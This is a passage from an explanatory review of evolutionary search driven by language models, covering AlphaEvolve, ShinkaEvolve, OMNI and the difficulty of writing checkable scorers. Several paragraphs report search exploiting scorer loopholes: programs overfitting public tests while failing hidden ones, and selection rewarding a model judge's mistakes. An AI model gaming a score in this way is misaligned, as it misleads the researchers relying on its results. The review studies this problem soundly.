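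Many of the later gains also came from adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with an ordinary automatic method, testing each program only 24 times. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the full evolutionary run. In one case, the run had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, and an earlier program scored 0.886 after tuning.

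Selection is still useful despite these results. Even independent samples need a scorer to pick out the best one, and some searches benefit from building on earlier successes. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve improved with stronger language models, but did worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of earlier successes. Zhang and colleagues likewise reported worse results when they removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and always continued from the latest agent.

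Zhang, Chen and colleagues in Grenoble kept the selection rule fixed and changed the language model, testing 15 models on eight tasks such as finding short routes between cities. Each run lasted 30 generations of 10 offspring. Models that gave better answers without search usually finished with better results, but some whose first answers were nearly equal finished with very different results. On a route through 60 cities, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving, while Mistral 7B moved from one kind of solution to another without getting much better.

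The better language models more often produced candidates that beat their parents. Adding this rate to a statistical model raised the share of variation in final results that it explained from 20 to 37 percent. The link is partly true by definition, since a run with more improvements will tend to end higher. In a second, more convincing experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a good model's proposals with those of a model that gave similar first answers but improved less reliably. Results on the route and packing tasks worsened steadily as the share of replacements grew.

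Unlike in novelty search, more unusual candidates did not lead to better results overall. They helped only when the search stayed close to solutions that already scored well. The 15 models are all from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### The need for a checkable score

All of these systems need a program to evaluate each candidate. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tasks in which people must run experiments by hand. Suppose a search for a new material needs 5,000 candidates, and each takes a month to test. A laboratory that could test 100 at once would still need more than four years.

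Writing a good scorer can be hard even in mathematics. Google DeepMind's announcement says that the team set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who worked with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Finding the loopholes in a scorer can take much longer than writing its first version.

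A scorer can also mislead when its tests are noisy or too few. On one programming contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve's best program had gained points on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones. Gideoni and colleagues found a similar effect when they evolved ways of combining several calls to a language model to answer maths questions. The winners' accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points on new questions, and asking the model several times and taking the most common answer did better. As with Hamlin and colleagues' flies, the search had selected candidates that were partly lucky.

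*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that the most important discoveries introduce new concepts, such as number, entropy or gene, and that current AI mostly recombines concepts it got from people. The paper calls this the vocabulary gap. It also describes a verifier gap, which is the difficulty of judging a new concept whose value will only become clear later, perhaps on problems nobody could state before the concept existed.

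Part of their argument can be put in numbers. Adding a concept *π* to a language is worthwhile for a family of tasks if

*L*(*π*) + Σ *L*′(*f*) < Σ *L*(*f*),

where *L*(*π*) is the length of the concept's definition, *L*(*f*) is the length of the shortest solution to task *f* that the search can find without the concept, and *L*′(*f*) is the length with it. They also require that the concept bring some tasks within reach that were out of reach before. Suppose a new function takes 40 lines to define and shortens each solution from 100 lines to 70. For a single task, the total rises from 100 lines to 110, so a scorer that prefers short programs would reject the function. For 50 tasks, the total falls from 5,000 lines to 3,540. A scorer that sees only the first task can't know that the other 49 are coming.

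This is a good explanation of why the successes so far are concentrated in mathematics and programming. It is less convincing as a limit on evolution in general, because natural selection never favored anything for its future value either. Genes and body parts survived because they were useful at the time or did little harm, and some later became useful for something else. Cao and Yang themselves suggest keeping populations of apparently useless ideas until a use for them appears. An archive can do this, but it has to be large, because most of the ideas will never be useful.

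They also say that no current system could invent the concept of number without having learned any mathematics, but this is a thought experiment that they do not test. Cao and Yang note that programs such as DreamCoder already add reusable functions to their own libraries, though only within a fixed set of tasks.

A search for general intelligence would need a test of intelligence as its scorer. A language model can propose better candidates, but it doesn't help solve the problems with such tests.

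### Models as judges of interest

If nobody can write the score, a language model might replace it by judging which new tasks or ideas are worth pursuing. Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune proposed this in *OMNI* (2023). Earlier programs chose training tasks by how fast an agent was improving at them, but this can lead to training on endless trivial variations of one task. People recognise these variations as boring but find it hard to define why. A language model has learned about what people find interesting from huge amounts of text, so OMNI uses one to choose among the tasks the agent can learn. In a simple game world with many dull tasks, agents trained this way learned more than agents trained on tasks chosen by rate of improvement alone. A later version, OMNI-EPIC, also uses a language model to write the code for new environments, which removes XLand's restriction to a fixed set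 of parts.

Edward Hughes and colleagues (2024) make a broader case in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if later ones become harder to predict from what the observer has seen so far, and learnable if seeing more of the earlier ones makes later ones easier to predict. Television static is not learnable. Hughes and colleagues expect progress from combining open-ended search with large pre-trained models, which can supply a sense of what people would find interesting. They argue for building such a system but do not report one at the scale they have in mind.

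The definition depends on the observer, which is a problem if the observer is a language model. In Earle and colleagues' version of Picbreeder, for example, the model published some images that nobody could interpret. Selection would favor candidates that benefit from such mistakes as readily as those that exploit loopholes in a written score. Researchers can correct the model as long as they can still tell which of its choices are mistakes.
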